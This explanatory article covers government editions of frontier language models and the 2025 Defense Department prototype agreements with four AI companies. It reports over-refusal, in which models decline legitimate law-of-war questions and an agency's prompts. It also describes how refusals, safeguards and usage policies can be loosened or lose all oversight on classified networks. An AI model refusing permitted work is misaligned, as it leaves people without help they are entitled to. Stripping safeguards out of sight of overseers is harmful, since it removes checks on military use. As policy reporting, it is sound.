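# Government editions of frontier AI models and the 2025 Defense Department contracts

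## What a government edition of a language model is, and who buys it

A government edition of a language model is a version of a commercial model, or of the service around it, that the maker offers only to government customers. A language model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write answers, summarize documents or produce computer code. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sell language models to both the general public and the US government. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed an agreement with each company worth up to $200 million. Some government editions decline fewer requests than the public versions.

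Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is unremarkable by late 2026. The Defense Department also applies the word to companies. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described frontier AI companies as those that lead development of the most advanced models, research their use, and work on both their benefits and their risks. Besides answering questions, a frontier model with access to software tools can carry out a series of actions, such as searching several databases, comparing the results and drafting a report. The department calls this kind of task an agentic workflow, and the CDAO said the purpose of the awards was to develop such workflows.

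### What a refusal is

A refusal is a model's declining to do what a prompt asks, in whole or in part. (A prompt is the text that a user, or another program, gives to the model.) In the plainest case the model replies that it cannot help, for reasons of safety or policy. Other unhelpful replies are harder to classify, and FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, separated them from outright refusals:

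- In a deflection, the model neither declines nor answers. It gives a generic, high-level response or changes the subject.
- Sometimes the model declines because it lacks the information, and safety has nothing to do with it.
- A blank reply contains no text at all, presumably because software outside the model has stopped the answer.

A deflection may be worse than a refusal for a military user, who can mistake a fluent but empty paragraph for the best answer available. FitzGerald and colleagues work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and hold that a model must never refuse a legitimate request from a soldier. Their categories are useful even if one rejects that view.

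A staff officer reviewing a planned strike might tell a language model that the attack will probably kill 15 civilians and that intelligence rates the military advantage as significant, then ask what the main legal constraint is. Under the law of war, the attack may proceed only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, and the unit must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. A public model might decline to explain this because the question looks like a request for help killing civilians.

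*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, many of them old by now, on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Most of the models refused few or none of the questions. But two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, declined some questions about weapons control status, the orders that govern when a unit may fire. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off the refusals, even though the researchers had reviewed the questions by hand to keep violent material out. Models refused far more often in tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, which used open-ended requests written by Army veterans, but the veterans had chosen requests they expected models to refuse.

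Civilian agencies also have this problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A public health agency can have good reason to ask for things that a company would not want to give an anonymous user, and a model that serves everyone has few ways to tell the two apart.

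### Where a use can be stopped

A company can try to prevent certain uses of its model through the model's training, software that surrounds the model, and the contract with the customer. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the district court described all three for the commercial version of Claude.

Alignment training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. It usually comes after the model has learned from its main body of text. The company may show the model sample requests with good answers to imitate, or score the model's own answers and adjust it toward those that score well. The results become part of the model, so every copy has them, including a copy on a network the company cannot reach. To change them in a deployed Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, because it cannot patch the model as it would ordinary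 software.

Training shapes which requests a model tends to refuse, but the model can still make mistakes. It may answer a request its makers wanted it to refuse, or refuse a harmless one because of a word it contains. The model also has only the text it is given, so it cannot check that the person asking is an officer or that a target is as described in the prompt.

Real-time safeguards are software outside the model that scores or blocks prompts and answers. A typical safeguard is a second, smaller model that rates each exchange for signs of misuse, such as weapons development. If the rating is high enough, the safeguard can withhold the answer, regardless of what the main model would have written. A company can tighten or loosen this software without retraining anything. FitzGerald and colleagues counted blank replies separately for this reason, because they considered outside guardrails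 much easier to change or remove than a model's core behavior. This is also a weakness for the company, since a safeguard works only where someone runs it and only with the permissions it has. On Claude Gov, Anthropic's edition for national security customers, the safeguard records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy is the contractual set of rules on what customers may do with a model. It does not affect the model's answers, so the model will comply with a request that the policy forbids unless its training or a safeguard prevents it. The district court called the policy for defense work a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. The company would normally learn of a breach only from the customer or a third party.

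A contract can cover things that software handles badly, especially the purpose of a task. Sorting a table of telephone records is much the same job for a model whether the records belong to one foreign suspect or to millions of Americans, but a contract can allow the first use and forbid the second. A contract can also include a usage-policy exception, a written term that permits a particular customer to do something the general policy prohibits. An "any lawful use" clause goes further by replacing the company's usage limits with the limits set by law.

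Loosening one layer of restriction does not loosen the others. If a model's training has not changed, it can still refuse requests that the customer's contract allows, and a strict contract can prohibit uses even when the model would answer nearly everything. Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" described how the models behave, not what the customer had permission to do.

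### The customers

The CDAO works to speed up the Defense Department's use of data, analytics and AI. It made the 2025 awards under its own purchasing authority. It also supplies commercial models for general use to other parts of the department, including the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission.

The department goes by two names. "Department of Defense" comes from a 1949 act of Congress, and "Department of War" from a September 2025 executive order. Government documents since then mostly use the newer name, and courts have handled the change in different ways. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April 2026 order in which a federal appeals court referred to the Department of Defense, "which now calls itself the Department of War".

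Defense and intelligence agencies are the main buyers of government editions, and the only buyers of some. Anthropic built Claude Gov exclusively for US national security customers, and only people who work in classified environments may use it. Much of this business goes through intermediaries. The Defense Department has accessed Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defense contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government.

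Civilian agencies also buy government editions, often through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement covering the executive, legislative and judicial branches. The district court called the product in that agreement Claude Gov too, so the name does not always refer to a model that runs only on classified systems.

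### Security levels and networks

Before an agency can put its data into a commercial model, the service that hosts the model needs security approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, assesses cloud services for the whole government. FedRAMP's High level is for systems where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect on an organization or on individuals. Police, emergency, financial and health systems are typical cases.

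FedRAMP has replaced its Low, Moderate and High labels with certification classes A to D, with D replacing High, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Documents about the 2025 products use the old labels.

The Defense Department adds its own scale, the Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the department's technical security requirements, defines them in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

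| Impact Level | Information it covers | How department users typically connect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Material cleared for public release, and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect by law, regulation or policy although it is not classified | The department's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | The department's unclassified network |
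| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The department's Secret network |

For unclassified national security systems at Impact Level 5, the department requires FedRAMP High plus further controls. Claude received approval for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Top Secret information is above the Impact Level scale, and other department policies govern it.

DISA grants these approvals to a particular cloud service, not to the company behind it, so a model approved on one company's cloud is not automatically approved on another's. A facility clearance, by contrast, belongs to the company. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified projects. Approvals and clearances concern the protection of data and the trustworthiness of the supplier. They do not affect what a model will refuse, so a model with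 every approval could still decline to discuss a rifle.

For refusals, the divide between unclassified and classified networks matters more. The department's main unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet through gateways that the department controls. SIPRNet, its counterpart for Secret data, is separate. A cloud service for Secret data must run on dedicated equipment, apart from the provider's other infrastructure, and users reach it over private connections. The provider in effect builds a close copy of its commercial service on that equipment.

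A company that runs its model as an ordinary commercial service can watch for misuse and adjust its safeguards at any time. It can do neither once it hands over a copy for a classified system. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot afterward read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Alignment training is then the only layer that keeps working without anyone's cooperation, because safeguards depend on whoever operates the system and the usage policy depends on the customer keeping its promise to follow it.

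### Timeline

- **2024:** US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude.
- **March 2025:** The Defense Department begins using Claude Gov.
- **June 2025:** Anthropic announces Claude Gov to the public.
- **June 2025:** The Defense Department makes its award to OpenAI, worth up to $200 million.
- **July 14, 2025:** The CDAO announces the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together.
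- **February 27, 2026:** After Anthropic refuses to drop its last two usage limits, President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products.
- **March 3, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.
- **August 27, 2026:** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rules that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful.
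- **September 25, 2026:** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

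## The four 2025 awards as contracts

The Defense Department's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI paid for prototypes, or trial versions of tools that the department might later buy on a larger scale. Each award is legally an other transaction agreement, a form of contract for prototypes that is exempt from most federal procurement rules, although press reports just call the awards contracts. The department and the company negotiate most of the terms themselves, so they can also negotiate limits on how the military may use a model, both at signing and in later amendments.

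### How an other transaction agreement works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies standard terms for ordinary federal purchases on matters such as accounting and data rights. It does not govern other transaction agreements, so officials write terms to suit the project. In *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, likened this to starting with a "blank sheet of paper". The freedom may attract companies that normally avoid defense work. Some of them told the auditors they worried about their intellectual property and about having to build an accounting system just for the government.

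The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets out who may sign such an agreement and when. The heads of the military departments and of two defense technology agencies have this power, and the defense secretary can give it to other officials. The CDAO was the contracting office for the four AI awards.

If the department expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the agreement meets the law's conditions and that using this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the department must also notify the congressional defense committees 30 days in advance. The four AI awards have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but each is a separate agreement with a $200 million ceiling, well below the threshold for notifying Congress.

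The law also restricts who can take part. At least one of these conditions must hold:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

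Procurement records list all four AI awards as having significant participation by nontraditional contractors. Such contractors can be large. GAO classified Microsoft as nontraditional, although the department had committed $1.7 billion to it through other transaction agreements over four years.

The statute also defines "prototype" broadly, to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A language model that a company already sells can therefore count as a prototype if the company adapts it to a military task.

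Some ordinary procurement rules still apply, including the ethics rules and the requirement to hold a competition where practicable. An agreement that provides for payments above $5 million must normally let the head of GAO examine the company's records, though the law makes exceptions for companies with little history of government audits. Even so, GAO warned that these agreements can weaken accountability and make it harder to see what a contractor's work costs.

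The department has nonetheless expanded its use of other transaction agreements, committing $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for the department's main software purchasing process, and an executive order in April directed the department to prefer them more generally. The department's later acquisition strategy, which MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) summarizes, calls for using them where appropriate for both prototypes and the production that follows.

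### From prototype to production

A company that successfully completes a prototype project can receive a production contract without competing again, provided the department used competitive procedures to choose it for the prototype. If the production deal will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must also find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress. A defense procurement rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, also requires the original solicitation and agreement to have provided for a follow-on contract.

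The Navy used this route on the day the department announced OpenAI's award. Its Military Sealift Command gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. No other company could bid, because the work followed from a prototype agreement. The Army once gave Microsoft a far larger production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, for an augmented-reality headset, then cut back the program after technical problems.

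For an AI company, the chance to skip the next competition may be worth more than the prototype money. The department can use the follow-on exception only for companies it chose through competitive procedures, so it matters how it chose these four. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that xAI was a late addition that officials had not considered before March 2025, according to her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. She asked the department for xAI's full scope of work and how its contract differed from the others. Procurement records list all four awards as openly competed, which counts against the suspicion that officials chose xAI without competition, but that entry doesn't show how they compared the companies.

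### The money

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, with a value of $200,000,000 and an expected completion date of July 2026. At signing, the department obligated, or committed, $1,999,998 from its research and development budget.

The obligation was therefore about 1% of the ceiling:

$1,999,998 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 0.01

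The ceiling is the most the department may pay under the agreement. The department had not committed the other $198 million and might never do so. Calling the agreement "a $200 million contract" is therefore misleading, because OpenAI had secured only $2 million and the possibility of more. The agreement was also for a fixed amount, so payment did not depend on the company's recorded costs.

A month later, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) announced the other three agreements, with the same ceiling and the same initial obligation. The department had then committed just under $8 million of a possible $800 million across all four. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported the ceilings correctly in its text, but its headline overstated the awards. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business,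 more carefully called his company's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

The table combines the notices with later entries in HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The entries are *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for xAI.

| Company | Start | Listed end | Length | Ceiling | Known obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
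| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | June 15, 2027 | Two years, at first one | $200 million | About $2.0 million (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | Two years | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| Google | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | Two years | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| xAI | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | Two years | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |

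The third company in the July notice is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The notice does not mention xAI, but the CDAO named xAI as a recipient the same day, so AIQ Phase is evidently the entity through which xAI signed.

The end dates also differ between sources. The notices gave July 2026 for all four awards, but the database lists two-year terms, and Anthropic described its own award as a two-year agreement. Perhaps the department expected the first funded work to take a year. OpenAI's database entry originally had an end date of June 2026, and the department later added a year.

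The OpenAI entry is the most useful for working out what the department spent, because it is the most recent. By March 31, 2026, the recorded value had risen by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to supply its models on the department's classified networks, a big expansion of the work that brought almost no visible new money to this agreement. The entry also lists the agreement as fully funded, with no more money available through options. It mentions the $200 million ceiling only in the text of the original announcement.

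The department may have spent more than $2 million on OpenAI's models. It can also pay for them through other contracts, including those for platforms with commercial models built in, and public databases leave out classified contracts. An obligation is a commitment to pay, so it does not show when the department paid or how much the company received. For Anthropic, Google and xAI, the figures are from the first weeks of the agreements and may be far out of date.

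### What the companies agreed to deliver

The official notices describe the work in one sentence, which calls for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in both warfighting and administration. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes how the company would work out possible uses with the department, develop them and then design a prototype. On this description, the 2025 award paid for finding out what the military could do with the model. The department was already using Claude Gov by then.

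More detail came out in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued the department under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four agreements and their amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the documents.

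The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also include a clause that commits both sides to exchange data. Besides software, the documents cover briefings, tabletop exercises (in which participants talk through a made-up crisis) and forecasts of risk, so the companies were advising the department on AI as well as supplying it. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the extent of this collaboration had apparently never been spelled out.

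Later amendments added work. One, dated February 27, 2026, commits OpenAI to placing engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its system. The engineers can work with combatant commands and in theaters of operation, so some may support units in the field. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI contract documents released so far have no such section.

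Another OpenAI deliverable was testing and refining "Mission Models", versions of its models for national security work. One document defines these as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say that the document was a draft and that the final agreement has no such wording.

The dispute makes the released papers harder to rely on. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) says the publication requested only final, signed documents, and that none of the released pages was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later promised the correct one without giving a date. If the government did release a draft by mistake, other released pages could be drafts too. The broad terms common to all four agreements are safer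 to rely on than the exact wording of any one amendment.

### What became of each agreement

OpenAI and the department signed a revised version of their agreement on February 6, 2026, and extended it to classified networks on February 27. They did this by amending the prototype agreement, without first moving to a production contract. In September 2026 a department spokesperson still referred to active contracts with OpenAI, and the agreement's listed term runs until June 2027.

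The same day, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic over its usage limits. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the company to keep serving the department for no more than six months. The General Services Administration ended its separate agreement with Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote during the dispute, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, that the defense agreement was still in effect and that Claude was still supporting military operations.

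The six months were due to end in late August, just as the district court ruled for Anthropic. The appeals court's decision in September still leaves the department a legal basis for excluding the company. It is unclear whether officials formally terminated the 2025 agreement or stopped using it. By its terms, the agreement would last until July 2027.

Google and xAI both expanded their work with the department. According to thezvi, xAI had signed a contract for classified networks by the time of the Anthropic dispute, although its model was not yet ready to run there. Google reached a new deal in April 2026 (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). By early September the department had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the portal through which its staff use commercial AI models. Fortune (2026) described Claude as "notably absent"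 from the additions.

None of this establishes that a 2025 prototype has led to a production contract. A model can reach military users through an amendment, as OpenAI's did, or through a separate purchase. The department itself might have trouble determining which prototypes led to production. It tracks production deals made as other transaction agreements, but GAO found that it had no systematic way to track ordinary contracts that follow prototypes. The department agreed to start tracking them.

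## The warfighting and enterprise roles the contracts name

The public documents on the 2025 awards name few military tasks, and the official notices name none. According to the Department of Defense notice, OpenAI was to develop prototypes that address security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The notices for Anthropic, Google and xAI use almost the same words. Although the companies sell different products, the notices don't distinguish their tasks. They add only that most of the work would take place in the Washington area, which suggests development and meetings with officials more than support for units in the field.

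### What the two domains cover

In the department's vocabulary, warfighting means military operations and enterprise means the administration behind them. The CDAO had already sorted AI projects this way in 2024, when it set up a team called the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. According to Clark, in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, the team would start with four pilot projects that applied generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, to both domains. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* gives the uses that the CDAO listed under each heading:

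- Warfighting uses were planning operations, commanding forces and helping commanders decide, along with logistics, intelligence, cyber operations and information operations. The CDAO also included the development and testing of weapons, and "uncrewed and autonomous systems".
- Enterprise uses were financial systems, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal analysis, procurement, software development and cybersecurity.

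The 2025 notices do not refer to this list, so it does not bind anyone, but it is still the best public guide to what the CDAO meant by "warfighting" and "enterprise". Cyber work and logistics appear under both. Getting ammunition to a unit under fire would presumably count as warfighting and restocking a warehouse in Ohio as enterprise, although a model might do nearly the same calculations for both.

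Intelligence has also changed categories. The CDAO put it under warfighting in 2024 but listed it separately in July 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has also treated it separately, naming logistics, planning, modeling and simulation as the warfighting uses. By that definition, searching drone footage for enemy vehicles is intelligence work, even if a missile hits one of the vehicles an hour later. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model does no warfighting even when the model's output is used directly in combat.

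### Joint mission essential tasks

The July 2025 announcement of all four awards is slightly more specific. In it, CDAO chief Doug Matty said the department would speed up its use of advanced AI in "Joint mission essential tasks in our warfighting domain" and in intelligence, business and enterprise information systems.

A joint mission essential task is one that a commander has chosen as vital to an assigned mission. "Joint" means that more than one military service takes part. The commander chooses from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Universal Joint Task List*, which contains every approved task that joint organizations may have to perform. Each entry describes what a unit must do but not how to do it.

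Commanders and their staffs select tasks by going through the plans and orders for their missions and finding those on which success depends. For each task, they add the conditions under which the unit must perform it and a measurable standard. A commander who has to keep a sea lane open, for example, might select the resupply of ships, specify bad weather and a missile threat as the conditions, and set a time limit in hours. No command has the time or money to train for everything in the catalogue, so the shorter list also determines what its units practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JMETL Development Handbook* describes these tasks as a commander's "priority warfighting requirements".

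Matty was therefore talking about the core of military operations, not office work at a headquarters. But he did not say which tasks he had in mind, and each command has its own list. Targeting could well be among them. *JP 3-60*, the military's targeting doctrine, calls joint targeting "a fundamental task of the fires function", where fires means the use of weapons and other means against a target. The announcement does not mention targeting, though, and the phrase would fit the resupply of ships equally well.

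### What each company announced

OpenAI described its award in almost entirely administrative terms. When it launched its government business, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the contract would help the department work out how frontier AI could "transform its administrative operations". Its three examples were improving how service members and their families get health care, simplifying how officials look at data on programs and purchases, and supporting "proactive cyber defense".

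The department published its notice, which included the word "warfighting", the same evening. The next day an unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the department needed agentic workflows "to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". Lethality, the ability to kill and destroy, has little to do with health care or purchasing data. Breaking Defense also heard from the office, and its *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared the workflows to virtual personal assistants that take over mundane tasks. The department's own staff may not have agreed on what they were buying.

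OpenAI soon gave a broader account too. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in response to questions, that the contract would explore where the company's tools could "improve military operations and cybersecurity", save staff time and support service members. The applications were "yet to be determined" and could involve any of OpenAI's services. The company's public announcement had left out the military side.

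The difference may be innocent. A prototype agreement is meant to find out what a technology is good for, and in June 2025 nobody had done that yet. In August a defense official told DefenseScoop that the department would choose its technical approaches "based on mission need and industry capabilities" and would assess the models' risks during prototyping. OpenAI's three examples may have been its real plans at the time, but the department's wording was the better guide to what followed. Within nine months OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks and its engineers in military commands, which a reader would not have expected from the June announcement.

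Anthropic did not name a military task. It promised prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning they would get additional training on a smaller, specialized set of material from the department. Anthropic would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and would exchange technical findings, performance data and feedback from operations. Anticipating adversaries' use of AI is the closest the announcement comes to a specific role, but it is advisory work for which the department would not necessarily need Claude.

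The same announcement describes Anthropic's earlier defense business through Palantir, a data analytics company that works for the military. Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks", where defense and intelligence organizations used it to process large amounts of complex data. This description is more concrete than anything Anthropic said about the new award.

Google's announcement is mostly about products. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, wrote that the department "may deploy" Google's AI chips, its data centers and Agentspace, a product for running AI agents on an organization's own data. Kelly described the aim as spreading agentic AI "across enterprise systems" and named no warfighting role. Kelly mentioned specific tasks, summarizing policy handbooks and drafting email, only when writing about the GenAI.mil portal, for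 which the CDAO chose Google's Gemini as the first model.

xAI (2025) put its announcement under the heading "Bringing frontier AI to the frontlines", but none of the uses it listed belongs on a front line. It offered custom models for national security and science, engineers with security clearances, and applications in health care, fundamental research and national security. These were offers to government customers in general. The company mentioned the defense award near the end, next to the news that any federal agency could now buy its products, and did not connect it to any of the uses.

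### What the released agreements add

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026 go somewhat further than the announcements. According to Biddle, the prototypes were for uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence, across all the armed forces.

The list includes automated decision-making, though none of the companies mentioned it in their award announcements. The term is broad enough to cover software that approves travel claims or decides which aircraft to send where. OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement rules out "high-stakes automated decisions". If so, the company and the department had to agree on what counts as high stakes, and the public has not seen that definition.

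The phrase "autonomous systems" is also ambiguous. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the companies had signed contracts to build autonomous systems for the military long before they announced firm limits on autonomous weapons, which she considers a reason to doubt the limits. In the CDAO's 2024 list, the phrase appears next to "uncrewed" and most naturally means drones and other vehicles. An AI company could use the same phrase for a software agent that works unsupervised, in which case the contracts would not conflict with a limit on weapons. Goodfriend's argument depends on the military meaning, which is plausible in a defense contract but unproven.

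OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 allows the company's embedded engineers to work in "warfighting support settings". The phrase suggests work close to operations but doesn't specify a mission. The government redacted everything under the amendment's heading on Mission Models. In the disputed earlier document, these models were for "national security problem sets", but The Intercept found no explanation of what those problems were.

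The table lists the named roles, roughly from vaguest to most specific. The third column gives each role's domain, following the CDAO's 2024 list where a document does not assign one.

| Role | Who names it, and where | Domain | How concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "National security problem sets" | Disputed OpenAI contract document, in The Intercept | Unclear | No problem named |
| Joint mission essential tasks | CDAO, July 2025 announcement | Warfighting | A category that differs by command |
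| Business and enterprise systems | CDAO and Kelly, July 2025 announcements | Enterprise | A category |
| Automated decision-making | The four agreements, in Biddle | Unclear | No decision named |
| "Autonomous systems" | Company contracts, in Biddle | Probably warfighting | Could mean vehicles or software |
| National security and science applications | xAI, July 2025 announcement | Unclear | Fields only, not tied to the award |
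| Intelligence | CDAO announcement; the four agreements, in Biddle | Warfighting, or a category of its own | A field |
| Logistics | The four agreements, in Biddle | Either | A field |
| Forecasting hostile uses of AI | Anthropic, award announcement | Unclear | A task, without examples |
| Engineers in military commands | OpenAI amendment of February 2026, in Biddle | Warfighting | Job and places named, missions not |
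| Proactive cyber defense | OpenAI, June 2025 announcement | Either | A field with a stated purpose |
| Program and acquisition data | OpenAI, June 2025 announcement | Enterprise | The type of data named |
| Health care for service members and families | OpenAI, June 2025 announcement | Enterprise | The beneficiaries named |

The enterprise roles are generally more concrete than the warfighting roles. Secrecy probably explains part of this, since a military has good reason not to publish how it plans operations. Public relations may also explain some of it, since three of the four companies could have mentioned intelligence analysis or planning without revealing anything secret, as Anthropic did when it described its work with Palantir.

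### Target selection and weapons release

The official notices, the companies' announcements and the contract phrases quoted by The Intercept do not mention choosing targets or releasing weapons. Goodfriend said that company engineers were helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing", but that is her interpretation of the deals rather than their wording. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that the contracts exclude these uses, because so much of the released paperwork is blacked out.

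*JP 3-60* defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a suitable response to each. Much of this is work with documents and data, such as comparing reports on a site, ranking a list or checking it against the commander's aims. A language model could do much of it without being connected to a weapon. The public version of ChatGPT refuses at least part of this work, and when The Intercept asked for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, it replied that it could not provide such a scheme. A military that wanted this kind of help would need a version that behaves differently, so the lack of task descriptions for OpenAI's Mission Models matters more.

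The notices do not exclude any use either. In June 2025 OpenAI said that everything done under its award had to comply with its usage policies. An official told Breaking Defense that those policies prohibited use "for the development or use of weapons". That rule plainly covers releasing a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers target selection, because an officer can rank targets without using a weapon, even though the ranking's only purpose is to support the use of one. The rule was also hard to reconcile with the CDAO's 2024 list, which included weapons development among the warfighting uses.

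OpenAI's more recent limit is narrower. The company told Biddle that its agreement bars the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Ranking targets for a human officer who then orders the strike would break neither this rule nor the limit Anthropic defended in its dispute with the department, which concerned fully autonomous lethal weapons. The award announcements from Google and xAI contain no exclusions. Judging from the public texts, none of the four awards names helping people select targets as a role for a model or clearly forbids it.

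### Reported use on unclassified systems

Reported staff uses of the models on unclassified networks match the enterprise wording well. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government edition of Gemini, and by the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

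This work is useful, but it falls short of the agentic workflows the awards were supposed to produce. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official complained that GenAI.mil would not let him build agents, connect other software to the models or use them in his inbox. He said that with a personal Claude subscription at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Other staff may have had better access, since a CDAO team had taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents that July. One official's experience is weak evidence about a system with 1.7 million users, but it suggests that routine assistance had spread much faster than automation.

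### Reported use in operations

The best-known case of operational use involves Claude. Biddle recounts a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Defense Secretary Hegseth had already moved to ban Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the six months he had allowed for the changeover had not ended.

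"Target identification" could mean recognizing a missile launcher in a satellite image, matching a building to a name in an intelligence report, or proposing that the military strike either of them. Only the last is target selection as the doctrine uses the term. The phrase does not establish whether Claude chose what to bomb or how much weight officers gave its output.

Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the district court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what users ask its model on classified systems. That finding means only people in the military can say what part Claude played.

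The evidence suggests that the use of Claude described in the Iran reports did not result from Anthropic's 2025 award. The military was already using Claude on classified networks through Palantir before the award. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes the wide use of Claude in the department to this partnership, and adds that the department used the model separately from Palantir to analyze imagery and other intelligence data. The CDAO made a similar distinction in its July 2025 announcement, which presented the awards as a way to develop new workflows and mentioned separately that staff could already use commercial models inside existing platforms.

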